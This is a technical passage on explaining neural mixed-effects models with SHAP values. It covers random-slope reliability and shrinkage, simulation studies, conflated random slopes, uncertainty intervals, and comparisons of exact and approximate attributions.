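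The Shapley Taylor index, also limited to pairs, would distribute the same remainder differently, giving 1/3 to each pair and zero to the single inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the Shapley Taylor index, the Faith-Shap index and $n$-Shapley values all agree when $n$ is large enough. If two of them disagree, the model contains interactions among more inputs than the explanation allows for.

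Interactions in real models can involve a large number of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how many inputs the interactions involved on average in several kinds of classifier, though not in neural networks. Models that combine many trees, or that predict from the most similar past cases, often relied on interactions among many inputs. More complex models were not always more accurate, and additive models were often nearly as accurate. An analyst who needs individual explanations may therefore lose little accuracy by restricting the shared network to effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs from the start.

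The number of terms grows quickly with $n$:

| Inputs | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |

For $M$ inputs, there are $M(M+1)/2$ single-input and pairwise terms, and $2^M - 1$ terms when interactions of every order are included. A participant in a study with 20 phone measures would receive 210 numbers for each day even if the report stopped at pairs. Many may be close to zero, but someone has to decide which of the rest to show.

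Computing time is a separate limit. Even an analyst who reports only pairs must evaluate every subset of inputs, unless the type of model allows a shortcut. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents software that computes interactions of any size. It provides stored, complete results for test problems with up to 16 inputs (65,536 subsets) and approximations for larger problems. One of these approximations, *SHAP-IQ* (2023), evaluates all of the smallest and largest subsets and a random sample of the others, up to a fixed total number of evaluations.

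Estimating the value function from a limited number of background observations adds another source of error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns, whose only component is an interaction among a chosen number of inputs. With enough background samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects. A 56-day diary is a small sample by this standard. The calculation can be exact for those 56 days and still estimate the interactions poorly over the person's usual range of days.

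Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, reduces the number of terms instead of adding more. It searches for groups of inputs that interact, directly or through other inputs, and gives each group one joint attribution. In their example, $x_1$ gets 1 and the group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ gets 2. The number of search steps grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for some very simple functions, while attributions to groups can succeed.

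Grouping works well when the model consists of separate parts. In a network where every input interacts with some other input, the groups can merge until one contains everything, and its attribution is just the prediction minus the baseline. Random slopes make this more likely if the participant identifier is an input, because the identifier interacts with every input that has a random slope, which puts them all in one group. The analyst should therefore hold the person fixed before searching for groups.

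Separate interaction terms do not remove the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Exact recovery gives each term the right value for one case but does not show how that value changes for nearby inputs. Hugo's networks A and B have no interactions, and +1 is the exact value of the sleep component in both. For the same reason, Günther and colleagues could prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers every component's value.

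The analyst can see the shape of a component by plotting one person's attributions for sleep against hours of sleep over many days. In a test by Bordt and von Luxburg on an additive model, the KernelSHAP values for different cases lay almost exactly on the model's curve. Interactions scatter the points around the curve, because the same amount of sleep gets different attributions on different days. A smooth-looking plot can still miss a bend between two recorded values, so the analyst should also run the model at values in between.

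## Simulations: how well a person's own slope can be learned

A model has to estimate each person's slope from a limited number of days, and any error in that slope carries over into a faithful SHAP value. When the relationship is a straight line, a short formula gives the typical size of this error. Simulations show how closely the errors of neural networks match the formula, because researchers generate the data themselves and so know the true values.

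### Reliability and shrinkage

Carla's true slope is −0.3 points of mood per hour of sleep, the sum of a shared slope of 0.5 and a personal deviation of −0.8. Suppose the model has the shared slope right. If we fitted a separate line to her $n$ days, its slope would differ from the true one by a random error with variance $\sigma^2/(n s^2)$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unexplained day-to-day changes in her mood, and $s^2$ is the within-person variance of her sleep (the average squared distance from her own mean).

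The true deviations of all participants have variance $\tau^2$. Separate lines for many people with diaries like Carla's would therefore have slopes with a total variance of $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/(n s^2)$, of which only the first part reflects real differences. The reliability of the slopes is the real share:

$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/(n s^2)}$$

The best linear unbiased predictor multiplies the difference between the slope of Carla's own line and the shared slope by the reliability, $R$. Averaged over all the diaries she could have kept, her fitted slope is then $\beta + R\,b_i$. With $R = 0.3$, that is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.26. For a night two hours longer than the group's mean, the SHAP value with the person held fixed would average +0.52, although her true slope of −0.3 implies −0.6.

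A study can easily, and unintentionally, end up with a reliability as low as 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the slopes across people, 2 points for the noise in mood, and one hour for each person's sleep, the formula simplifies to $R = n/(n+16)$.

| Days in Carla's diary | $R$ | Average fitted slope | Chance that the fitted slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | +0.26 | 13% |
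| 14 | 0.47 | +0.13 | 31% |
| 28 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 52% |
| 56 | 0.78 | −0.12 | 72% |
| 112 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 89% |

Carla needs about four weeks before the model is more likely than not to get the sign right. Her case is harder than most because her slope is 1.6 standard deviations below the average. For the group as a whole, shrinkage reduces the average squared error of a slope after one week from 0.57 to 0.17. Giving everybody the shared slope would produce an error of 0.25, so the unshrunken slopes are worse than ignoring individual differences. But for people with unusual slopes, shrinkage pulls the estimates too close to the average.

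If the model's assumptions hold, people with a fitted slope of 0.26 have true slopes that average 0.26, even after shrinkage. After one week, though, those true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.42, so more than a quarter of them are negative.

*On the use of empirical Bayes estimates as measures of individual traits* confirms with theory and simulated data that predicted random effects are biased towards zero, by an amount that depends on the noise in the outcome and the variance of the input, among other things. Researchers often use such estimates to find outliers or as predictors in a second analysis. SHAP values lend themselves to the same uses and have the same problem. If two people had Carla's true slope, but one had a week of data and the other had 16 weeks, they would on average get attributions of opposite sign for the same night. The difference would mostly reflect how long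 each person had kept the diary.

Reliability rises not only with the number of days but also when people's true slopes differ more, when the input varies more within each person, and when less of the outcome is noise. *Studying within-person variation and within-person couplings in intensive longitudinal data* (Neubauer and Schmiedek, 2020) describes the same dependence for within-person couplings, such as the link between a person's daily stress and negative mood. In the sleep example, someone whose sleep varies by only half an hour needs four times as many days as Carla for the same reliability, so they reach 0.47 after 56 days rather than 14. A study that asks participants to vary their bedtime can therefore measure their slopes more reliably than a longer study that only observes them.

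Correlated inputs also reduce reliability, because only the variation in sleep that the other inputs do not predict helps to identify the slope for sleep. If sleep and exercise have a within-person correlation of 0.9 and the model learns both slopes from the same 56 days, the reliability of the slope for sleep can fall from 0.78 to 0.40.

People's slopes can differ even when reliability is low. Neubauer and Schmiedek cite a study of schoolchildren in which a better mood went with better working memory in some children and slightly worse working memory in others. With low reliability, it is hard to tell which children show which pattern.

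A model can predict mood nearly as well as possible and still have the wrong sign for some people's slopes, so checking its predictions may not reveal the error. A fitted slope of +0.26 differs from Carla's true slope by 0.56, which adds 0.31 to her average squared prediction error if the model estimates her mean mood correctly. The noise alone contributes 4, so her error rises by only 8%. Across all participants with one-week diaries, errors in the slopes raise the average squared error by about 4%.

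### Neural networks tested against known random effects

The formula takes the shared part as known. Hasan, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation, Consistency, and Prediction in Generalized Neural Network Mixed Models*, study what happens when a neural network must learn it. They use the model of Mandel and colleagues, a shared network plus random effects, and split the error of its prediction, before conversion by the link function, into three terms:

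$$\hat\eta_{ij}-\eta_{ij} = \bigl[\hat f(x_{ij}) - f^{*}(x_{ij})\bigr] + \bigl[f^{*}(x_{ij}) - f_0(x_{ij})\bigr] + z_{ij}^{\top}(\hat b_i - b_i)$$

Here $f_0$ is the true shared function, $f^{*}$ is the function that a network of the chosen size would learn from unlimited data, and $\hat f$ is the function the network actually learned. More data reduce the first term, a larger network can reduce the second, and the third depends on the person.

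Hasan and colleagues prove that $\hat b_i$ converges to the true $b_i$ as the number of observations from that person, $n_i$, grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the model has the right form, that the estimated shared function converges to the true one, and that enough data from a person would identify a single value of $b_i$. They state that it does not guarantee recovery of anyone's random effect when the number of observations per person stays bounded, so recruiting more people can't replace collecting more observations from each person.

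They then generated 500 datasets for each of six combinations of the number of people and the number of observations. The true shared function was $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_2^2 + x_3x_4$, with four independent inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each person had a random intercept with variance 0.25, and the continuous outcomes had noise with variance 1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units on 70% of each person's observations.

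For a random intercept, $s^2$ in the reliability formula is replaced by 1. If the shared part is known, the correlation between true and estimated effects should be $\sqrt{R}$. The table compares $\sqrt{R}$, calculated from the 70% of the data used for training, with the simulated correlations. For yes-or-no outcomes, $\sqrt{R}$ is an approximation, as explained below.

| People | Observations each | Continuous: simulated | Continuous: $\sqrt{R}$ | Yes-or-no: simulated | Yes-or-no: $\sqrt{R}$ |
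|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.597 | 0.68 | 0.327 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.770 | 0.80 | 0.486 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.870 | 0.88 | 0.623 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.782 | 0.80 | 0.493 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.786 | 0.80 | 0.498 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.873 | 0.88 | 0.632 | 0.64 |

The network comes close to the formula except in the smallest datasets, where it also has trouble learning the shared function. For continuous outcomes, the correlation is 0.770 with 50 people and 10 observations each. Increasing the number of people to 200 raises it only to 0.786, while keeping 50 people and increasing the observations to 20 each raises it to 0.870. Koch, Jaehne and colleagues (2025), in *Idiographic interrater reliability measures for intensive longitudinal multirater data*, found a similar pattern in a different model, of how well a person's own ratings agree with a partner's. The number of time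 points mattered most for the person-specific coefficients, and the number of participants mattered most for the variances of the random effects.

Yes-or-no outcomes carry much less information than continuous ones. When the probability of a "yes" is $p$, each answer adds about $p(1-p)$ to the precision of a random intercept on the log-odds scale, compared with 1 for a continuous measurement in this simulation. The average of $p(1-p)$ here was 0.198, so a study would need about five times as many yes-or-no answers as continuous measurements for the same reliability. With five answers from each of 50 people, the average squared error of the estimated intercepts was 0.219, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving everyone an intercept of zero. The shared function was also unstable in that setting, with a squared error of 6.6 compared with 0.37 for continuous outcomes. Splitting a mood score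 into "good" and "bad" days can therefore discard much of the information needed to learn about individuals.

These simulations had only random intercepts. The correlations in the table show that a network can estimate a person-specific number about as well as theory allows. They do not measure the accuracy of any attribution to an input, because a random intercept cancels out of every SHAP value when the person is held fixed and the outcome is on the scale where effects add up. A slope is usually harder to estimate. An input spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of only 1/12. If one of the four inputs had a random slope with the same variance as the intercept, 0.25, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.47 with 20 observations per person, compared with 0.88 for the intercept.

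Hasan and colleagues also made the conditions favourable by giving the fitting procedure the true variance of the random effects, which an analyst would have to estimate, and by fitting a model of the same form as the one that generated the data.

### A simpler model that predicted better

Hasan and colleagues also analysed smartphone data from 15 people with schizophrenia, observed for about 90 days. Each person contributed between 2 and 121 observations, with an average of 53. They trained three models with 15 predictors on 70% of each person's observations and used them to predict the rest. For continuous depression scores, the mean squared errors were 0.041 for the linear mixed model, 0.178 for the neural mixed-effects model, and 0.297 for an ordinary neural network without random effects.

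Both mixed models had random intercepts, so they differed mainly in the shared part, where a straight-line function did much better than a network. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the extra flexibility was unnecessary for this outcome. Even if SHAP values described the neural mixed-effects model perfectly, they would be explaining a model with more than four times the squared error of the simpler one. Some of the curves and interactions they showed would probably be artefacts of fitting a network to data from 15 people.

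The ranking changed when Hasan and colleagues split the depression scores at the median. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-score observation above a random low-score one, was 0.926 for the ordinary network, 0.893 for the neural mixed-effects model and 0.841 for the generalised linear mixed model. Every person in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the ordinary network may have learned to recognise people from their usual phone use. None of the models had random slopes, and neither ranking shows how well a model can learn one patient's response to one input.

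### People without past outcomes

Someone who has just joined a study has $n = 0$, so their reliability is zero and the shrinkage formula gives the shared slope. This agrees with Slavutsky and colleagues' result for new groups. A new participant with Carla's true slope would therefore get a SHAP value of +1.0 for an eight-hour night.

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, calculate what this does to predictions. They study linear models and clusters such as hospitals, but the same mathematics applies to people. When a random intercept with variance $\tau_0^2$ and a random slope with variance $\tau_1^2$ are uncorrelated, the expected squared error for a new cluster at input $x$ is

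$$\text{error from estimating the shared part} \;+\; \tau_0^2 + \tau_1^2x^2 \;+\; \sigma^2$$

More training clusters reduce only the first term. In one of their simulations, the intercepts had a variance of 4, and the slopes, the noise and the input each had a variance of 1, so no model could get the average error below 6 without outcomes from the new clusters. With 50 training clusters of 20 observations each, the model with the correct random effects had an error of 6.14. It had estimated the shared part almost exactly but still had no information about the new clusters' slopes.

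Random slopes in the training model can still improve predictions for newcomers, because they improve the estimates of the shared coefficients. In training data with 200 observations from ten clusters of equal size, the model with random slopes reduced the error by 3.6% with 10 predictors and 17.5% with 50, compared with an ordinary regression that ignored the clusters. Zhang and colleagues also predicted the length of intensive-care stays in 20 hospitals that had contributed no training data. A model with random intercepts had only a 5% lower error than ordinary regression, although they had chosen hospitals with unusual lengths of stay, where they expected a clear advantage. Such an improvement does not show whether a new hospital or patient has the average slope.

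New and existing participants benefit from different kinds of data. With 1,000 observations in total, the error for new clusters was 6.14 when the observations came from 50 clusters and 6.50 when they came from ten. Researchers should recruit more people if they need a good estimate of the shared slope, and collect more days of data from each person if they need individual slopes.

Once a newcomer has reported some outcomes, an analyst can estimate a personal slope without retraining the shared part. In the diary example, the shared slope of 0.5 has the wrong sign for the 16% of newcomers whose own slopes are negative. Personal slopes fitted to a week of each person's data still have the wrong sign for about 15% of people, and those fitted to 56 days for about 9%. The one-week slopes are more accurate on average than the shared slope, but they are barely better for identifying who should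 sleep less.

### Random slope or learned interaction

A model can also represent differences between people without random slopes. Suppose that a fifth of the participants, including Carla, work night shifts and have a slope of −0.3, while everyone else has a slope of 0.7. The average slope is then 0.5. A model without information about shifts has to represent Carla's difference from this average as a random slope of −0.8. If shift work is an input, a network can instead learn an interaction between shift work and sleep in the shared part.

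Some models that combine boosted decision trees with random intercepts rely on this possibility and omit random slopes. Their designers assume that much of the apparent variation in slopes comes from interactions and curved relationships that the trees can learn from the recorded inputs. This is plausible when the relevant characteristics are in the data, but the model can account for differences with unrecorded causes only through the intercepts and the noise.

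Two models that represent Carla's slope differently can make identical predictions but give different SHAP values. With a random slope and the person held fixed, an eight-hour night gets a SHAP value of −0.6. If her slope instead comes from an interaction with shift work and the background data are everybody's days, SHAP treats shift work as an ordinary input and gives it half the interaction. Sleep then gets +0.2, as it did when the participant identifier was an input. To hold the person fixed in this second model, the analyst must also set every stable characteristic in the background rows, such as shift work, age or diagnosis, to Carla's value, which restores the −0.6.

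The distinction also matters for shrinkage and for new participants. An interaction with shift work gives a new participant who works nights a slope of −0.3, which a random slope cannot do. But in a dataset of 15 or 38 people, the combination of age, sex and diagnosis may identify each participant. A flexible network could then memorise individual slopes in its shared part, where the penalty on random effects does not apply and the reliability formula does not describe the estimates. An analyst can test for this by training the model without some participants and comparing the slopes it predicts for them with slopes fitted to their own diaries. A real interaction should also hold for the people left out.

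### Conflated random slopes

A random slope can also mix two kinds of information about a person. Many models multiply $b_i$ by the raw input, and this product has a within-person and a between-person part, as Carla's attribution did:

$$b_i x_{ij} = b_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_i) + b_i\bar x_i$$

The second part affects a person's average mood. Rights and Sterba (2021) likewise split the variance that random slopes explain into within-person and between-person portions. The two portions are equal if we measure sleep from the group's mean and average sleep varies as much across people as one person's sleep varies from night to night.

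*On the common but problematic specification of conflated random slopes* calls this mixing random conflation. Researchers have long known about fixed conflation, where one shared slope describes both within-person and between-person differences. A common remedy is to add each person's mean as an input with its own shared slope. The paper shows that this separates the shared slopes but leaves the random ones conflated, and that the model may then underestimate or overestimate how much slopes differ between people.

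This happens because the second part, $b_i\bar x_i$, makes people's average moods more spread out the further their average sleep is from the group's. If the data do not show this pattern, the model can fit better with a smaller $\tau^2$. If average moods are more spread out among very long and very short sleepers for some unrelated reason, the estimate of $\tau^2$ may be larger. An error in $\tau^2$ changes the shrinkage for everyone. If $\tau^2$ were estimated at half its true value in the earlier example, a 56-day diary would give a reliability of 0.64 instead of 0.78, and Carla's average fitted slope would move from −0.12 to almost zero.

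Conflation can also distort one person's slope directly. Ida sleeps 1.5 hours longer than the group average, and her true slope equals the shared slope of 0.5. A chronic illness keeps her mood 2 points below what the model predicts from her sleep. The model attributes part of this gap to a lower slope, because lowering the slope of someone who sleeps longer than average also lowers her predicted mood. If random intercepts have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with slopes, her fitted slope averages 0.23 after a week of diary entries and 0.36 after 56 days. With the same diary, it would average 0.5 if the random slope applied only to departures from her own mean sleep.

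*On the common but problematic specification of conflated random slopes* gives two remedies. The first is to subtract the person's mean from the input, which Neubauer and Schmiedek also recommend, even for yes-or-no inputs such as whether a stressful event occurred. The other keeps the raw input but adds a second random effect for the person's mean, so that $b_i$ no longer has to describe both. This requires estimating additional variances.

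In a neural mixed-effects model, the inputs can include both the person's mean and the daily departure from it, with the random slope attached only to the departure. SHAP then gives one value to the person's usual sleep and another to a particular night's departure from it. In a linear model with everybody's days as background, the departure on Carla's eight-hour night gets −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. Without separate inputs, getting this value requires using her own days as background. When personal weights apply to hidden features, centring the inputs is not enough, because a nonlinear function of centred inputs need not be centred.

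### Intervals for attributions

An attribution can carry the uncertainty of the slope behind it. In a linear model with known $\beta$, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, Carla's data leave her true deviation with a variance of $\tau^2(1-R)$ around its estimate $\hat b_i$. With the person held fixed, the SHAP value is the slope times a known distance, so a 95% interval for it is

$$(\beta+\hat b_i)(x-\bar x) \;\pm\; 1.96\,|x-\bar x|\,\tau\sqrt{1-R}$$

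With a week of data and an average fitted slope, Carla's attribution for eight hours of sleep is +0.51, with an interval from −1.12 to 2.15. With 56 days, it is −0.24 (−1.17 to 0.68). Both intervals contain the correct value of −0.6, but they also contain zero, so neither shows whether the long night raised or lowered her predicted mood. At the average fitted slope, the interval would exclude zero only after about 230 days. Uncertainty in the shared slope widens the interval by only about 3% with 38 participants and one-week diaries.

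The interval has zero width when the night's value equals the baseline, because the attribution is then zero whatever her slope is. A narrow interval therefore doesn't always mean that the model has estimated her slope precisely.

For a neural network, the analyst can get an interval from a Bayesian version of the model, which produces many draws, each a complete set of parameter values compatible with the data. Arslan (2024), in *The reliability of multilevel parameters in Bayesian regressions*, points out that the variance of a person's parameter across these draws already estimates its error. Arslan illustrates this with a simulated diary study of 300 people who take part for 14 days on average. The approach works for random intercepts, slopes and residual variances. For a random slope, a person's reliability is $1 - v/\tau^2$, where $v$ is the variance of that person's slope across draws.

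To get an interval for a SHAP value, the analyst computes the value once for each draw, using that draw's shared network and personal parameters, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The background rows and the subsets of inputs should be the same for every draw, so that the results differ only because of the parameters. This can be slow, but two common model designs allow shortcuts if the shared network is treated as fixed. When the random slope acts on a raw input, only the term $b_i(x-\bar x)$ changes between draws. When personal weights apply to the last hidden layer, the variance of input $k$'s SHAP value is $a^{\top}C_i\,a$, where $a$ is the vector of input $k$'s SHAP values for the hidden features and $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the person's weights across draws.

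In the earlier example with one hidden feature for sleep below seven hours and another for sleep above seven, $a$ was (−1, 0.5) and Carla's attribution was +0.35. If her weights were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 0.2, the attribution would have a standard deviation of 0.22 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.79.

Many neural mixed-effects models provide only one set of parameters. Resampling Carla's days and refitting such a model can produce an interval, but this interval reflects only how much her fitted slope would vary between diaries and misses the bias from shrinkage. With one-week diaries, her fitted slope has an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.23. An interval based on this spread would run from −0.39 to 1.41 for the eight-hour night and exclude the correct −0.6. It would be narrower than the Bayesian interval because every refit pulls her slope towards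 the same shared value.

Even the Bayesian interval has its nominal coverage only on average across people. With one-week diaries, it would contain the correct attribution for 95% of participants if the model's assumptions held, but only 87% of the time for someone with Carla's slope.

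## Controlled tests: explanations compared with known answers

The simulations by Hasan and colleagues compared fitted random intercepts with true ones, but they did not test any explanation. Researchers can test an explanation by comparing it with exact SHAP values, which they can calculate for a small network, or by adding an input they know to be irrelevant and checking whether it looks important. Where no right answer exists, they can repeat the calculation and see how much the result changes. Researchers have tried all three methods, but mostly on networks without random effects or by averaging importance over many people.

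### Approximate and exact SHAP values

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm that calculates exact interventional SHAP values for neural networks without evaluating every subset of inputs. The algorithm starts with all the subsets in one group and calculates lower and upper limits on how much an input can change the prediction within that group. It then splits the group by whether another input is known, and continues until the limits meet.

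On Ana's day with eight hours of sleep and a walk, for example, sleep raised her prediction by 0.75 if it became known first and by 1 if it became known after the walk, so its SHAP value must lie between 0.75 and 1. Splitting the subsets once, by whether the walk is known, gives the exact value of 0.875. In larger networks, the algorithm saves time when an input makes the same contribution in many subsets, because it can stop splitting that group.

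Boetius and colleagues trained networks on several tabular datasets and explained ten test cases from each, using 100 background rows. Evaluating every subset took nine seconds or less for up to 20 inputs, but ran out of memory with more. The new algorithm found exact values for up to 25 inputs. For one dataset with 60 inputs, it narrowed every SHAP value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. It could not find tight limits for three other datasets, all with fewer than 60 inputs.

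On three of the datasets, they also ran KernelSHAP 100 times per setting and recorded the largest error for any input. Even with the largest sample of subsets that fitted in memory, KernelSHAP was less precise than the exact algorithm. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster, but it does not show how large its error is. On one dataset, 100 runs took 346 seconds and the exact calculation took 25 seconds. On another, the times were 123 and 133 seconds.

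These are errors for single cases, the kind that matter for individual explanations. The networks had no random effects, but a neural mixed-effects model with the person held fixed is an ordinary network, so the same methods apply. Fifteen inputs have only 32,768 subsets, so an analyst with so few inputs can calculate exact SHAP values for the chosen background and has little reason to accept KernelSHAP's error.

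DeepSHAP is harder to justify for small studies. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* notes that DeepSHAP is exact for linear models but approximate for other networks. Suppose a hidden unit adds twice the sleep input to the exercise input, then outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 2, or zero if it doesn't. Both inputs are 0 in the background row and 1 on the day being explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Neither input raises the output alone, so the exact SHAP values are 0.5 each. DeepSHAP's usual rule divides the rise in proportion to what each input adds to the sum, which gives 0.67 to sleep and 0.33 to exercise.

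*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compares DeepSHAP with exact SHAP values across 14,000 cases, using a 12-input network that chooses corrections for errors in a quantum computer. DeepSHAP seemed to give more credit to one type of error, but the paper concludes that this did not change the interpretation. However, the comparison used correlations between the inputs' SHAP values across all cases. These correlations would be the same if DeepSHAP had doubled every value, so they cannot show how far DeepSHAP's values were from the exact ones in any one case.

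DeepSHAP's error matters less for comparing people if the random slopes act on raw inputs and the outcome is on the scale where effects add up. Each person's random-slope term is then linear, so DeepSHAP calculates its contribution exactly. Two people with the same inputs and background get the same error from the shared network, so the difference between their attributions is correct. If the random slopes act on hidden features instead, the error can differ between people.

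### Explaining the same case again

Another way to test an explanation is to repeat it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separates two reasons why a case's SHAP values can change. In one part of its experiment, the researchers retrained the model with different random seeds and kept the explanation settings the same. In the other, they kept the same model and drew five different sets of 100 background rows. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, two of them neural networks.

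In one example, a neural network rejected a loan application with high confidence. The first explanation listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important inputs. A second explanation of the same decision by the same network listed savings, current account status and credit history. Repeated explanations also differed for many other cases, including those with confident predictions. Two sets of SHAP values could be numerically close even when their rankings differed substantially. Some changes in ranking are harmless, such as a swap between two inputs with nearly equal attributions, but a completely different top three would mislead most applicants.

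Retraining generally caused more disagreement than changing the background on the two smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, while the reverse was usually true on the two larger ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. Diary datasets are often small too, so retraining is probably the greater concern for them.

The choice of background rows can still change the sign of an attribution for a night of near-average length. Suppose the nights in Carla's study have a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. The mean of 100 randomly chosen nights has a standard error of 0.15 hours, so with her slope of −0.3, her attribution for any night varies by about 0.045 between draws. That hardly matters for her eight-hour night, whose attribution is −0.6. For a night of 6.1 hours, the correct attribution is −0.03, and about a quarter of draws would make it positive. An analyst can avoid this by using all the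 rows, or at least keep it from distorting comparisons by using the same rows for everyone.

Comparisons between refitted models should use the same test cases. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and compared how they ranked pairs of features. When SHAP values were computed on the same test cases for every model, 23% of the pairs had an unstable order. The figure was 37% when the training and test data also differed between seeds. The experiment appears to concern average importance in boosted decision trees, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of a neural network's prediction for one person.

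Averaging the explanations from several refits does not necessarily solve the problem. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but one gene was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 data splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones. When Bensmail retrained a deep network with different seeds, most versions agreed on the direction of the attributions, but a minority reversed it.

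Bensmail also refitted a model from a published study on 20 resamples of its data. A standard average over the refits produced a list of 50 genes, but no single refit's list included more than 23 of them. These results concern attributions averaged over patients, but averaging over refits can also be misleading for one person. If eight refits gave Carla's sleep an attribution of −0.6 and two gave it +0.9, the average of −0.3 would match none of them, so it would be better to report all ten values.

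Stable attributions can also be wrong. If a diary is short, refits on the same data could produce attributions that agree closely but all have the wrong sign, because shrinkage affects them all in the same way.

### What mixed-effects networks have been tested on

Early work on mixed-effects networks was mainly about prediction. MeNets (2019) predicted where people were looking from repeated images of each person, and DeepGLMM (2020) combined a network with Bayesian random effects. Simchoni and Rosset's LMMNN (2021) uses the likelihood of a mixed model as its training loss to account for the correlation between observations from the same person or cluster (*Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks*). LMMNN can include random slopes for time, but the paper mainly tests whether it predicts better than competing methods.

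Nguyen and colleagues made the stronger claim that ARMED improves interpretability as well as prediction. ARMED has an additional classifier that predicts the cluster from the shared network's hidden features. Training penalises the shared network when this classifier predicts accurately, which pushes information about individual clusters into the random effects.

The first test used simulated points from two spirals, divided into ten clusters in which the spirals had different sizes. The network had to tell which spiral each point belonged to. One version added two irrelevant inputs that were related to the correct answer only through the clusters. The test compared each irrelevant input with the less important of the two real coordinates, using the size of the gradient as the measure of importance. A positive t-statistic means that the real coordinate was more important.

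| Model | Accuracy | t-statistic, first irrelevant input | t-statistic, second irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.1% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Cluster identifier as an input | 76.4% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| MeNets | 73.0% | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| LMMNN | 47.0% | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| ARMED | 74.5% | 12.6 | 18.2 |
| ARMED without the additional classifier | 68.5% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

ARMED separated real from irrelevant inputs most consistently, and removing its additional classifier eliminated most of the benefit. LMMNN also passed the test, even though its accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. A model can therefore rank the real inputs first without having learned how they affect the outcome. The model with the cluster identifier as an input was the most accurate, but it was worse than ARMED at separating real from irrelevant inputs.

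They then added five irrelevant inputs to the data on patients with mild cognitive impairment. None of these ranked among ARMED's ten most important inputs, whereas three did for the ordinary network, three for LMMNN and one for MeNets. This is good evidence that the shared part of ARMED resists some misleading associations. However, the importance scores were not SHAP values. They came only from the shared part, had no sign and were summarised over ten rounds of cross-validation. The comparison also did not show whether the model had the right slope for any site.

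The closest check of a cluster's own effects was a plot of the predicted boundaries between the spirals for three of the ten clusters. Only ARMED's boundaries grew and shrank with the true spirals. The plot compares predictions with a known answer for particular clusters, but it does not test how a method attributes those predictions to the inputs.

ARMED also predicted Alzheimer's disease better than the ordinary network, with an AUC of 0.926 compared with 0.884 at sites in the training data, and 0.837 compared with 0.806 at new sites. When Nguyen and colleagues assigned patients to sites at random, ARMED's AUC at the training sites fell to 0.889, so the random effects contained useful information about sites. ARMED did not outperform other mixed-effects networks in every test. On brain scans from sites in the training data, LMMNN had an AUC of 0.938 and ARMED 0.900.

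Wörtwein and colleagues tested Neural Mixed Effects on six datasets, again mainly for prediction. On the mood data, the average within-person correlation between predicted and actual mood was 0.209 with personal weights in the last layer, 0.138 with personal weights in every layer, and 0.119 with none. None of these differences was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.209 corresponds to about 4% of the day-to-day variance in mood, so even exact SHAP values would explain predictions that only weakly track a person's mood. Personal weights in every layer worked best for predicting ratings of emotion from recordings of ten actors.

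They also interpreted some of the personal parameters directly, without SHAP. The data were recordings of mothers and adolescents discussing family disagreements, divided into segments that observers had labelled as positive, aggressive, dysphoric or other. Half of the mothers had at least moderate symptoms of depression and had received treatment for it. The model learned a matrix for each person describing how likely each of these states was to follow another.

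The matrices differed between the two groups of families (p = 0.006), and six transitions differed significantly. Families in the depression group were more likely to move from positive to aggressive or dysphoric states, while the remaining families more often moved from "other" to positive. These differences are plausible, but the observers' labels already differed between the groups in how often each of the four states occurred, and nobody knew any individual's true matrix. Each person contributed about 47 training segments on average. A state never followed itself in these data, which leaves 12 possible transitions and about four segments for each. Individual matrices can be very imprecise and still show a difference when averaged over a group.

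In *Enabling Mixed Effects Neural Networks for Diverse, Clustered Data*, Tschalzev, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks could recover the true variance of random intercepts between clusters, which is closer to the personal part of the model. Their own method, MC-GMENN, alternates throughout training between drawing random effects from their estimated distribution and updating the network. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clusters and true variances of 0.1, 1 or 10.

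| Model | Average shortfall in AUC compared with the best model | Mean absolute error of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| MC-GMENN | 0.21% | 0.21 |
| LMMNN | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| ARMED | 8.12% | 0.79 |

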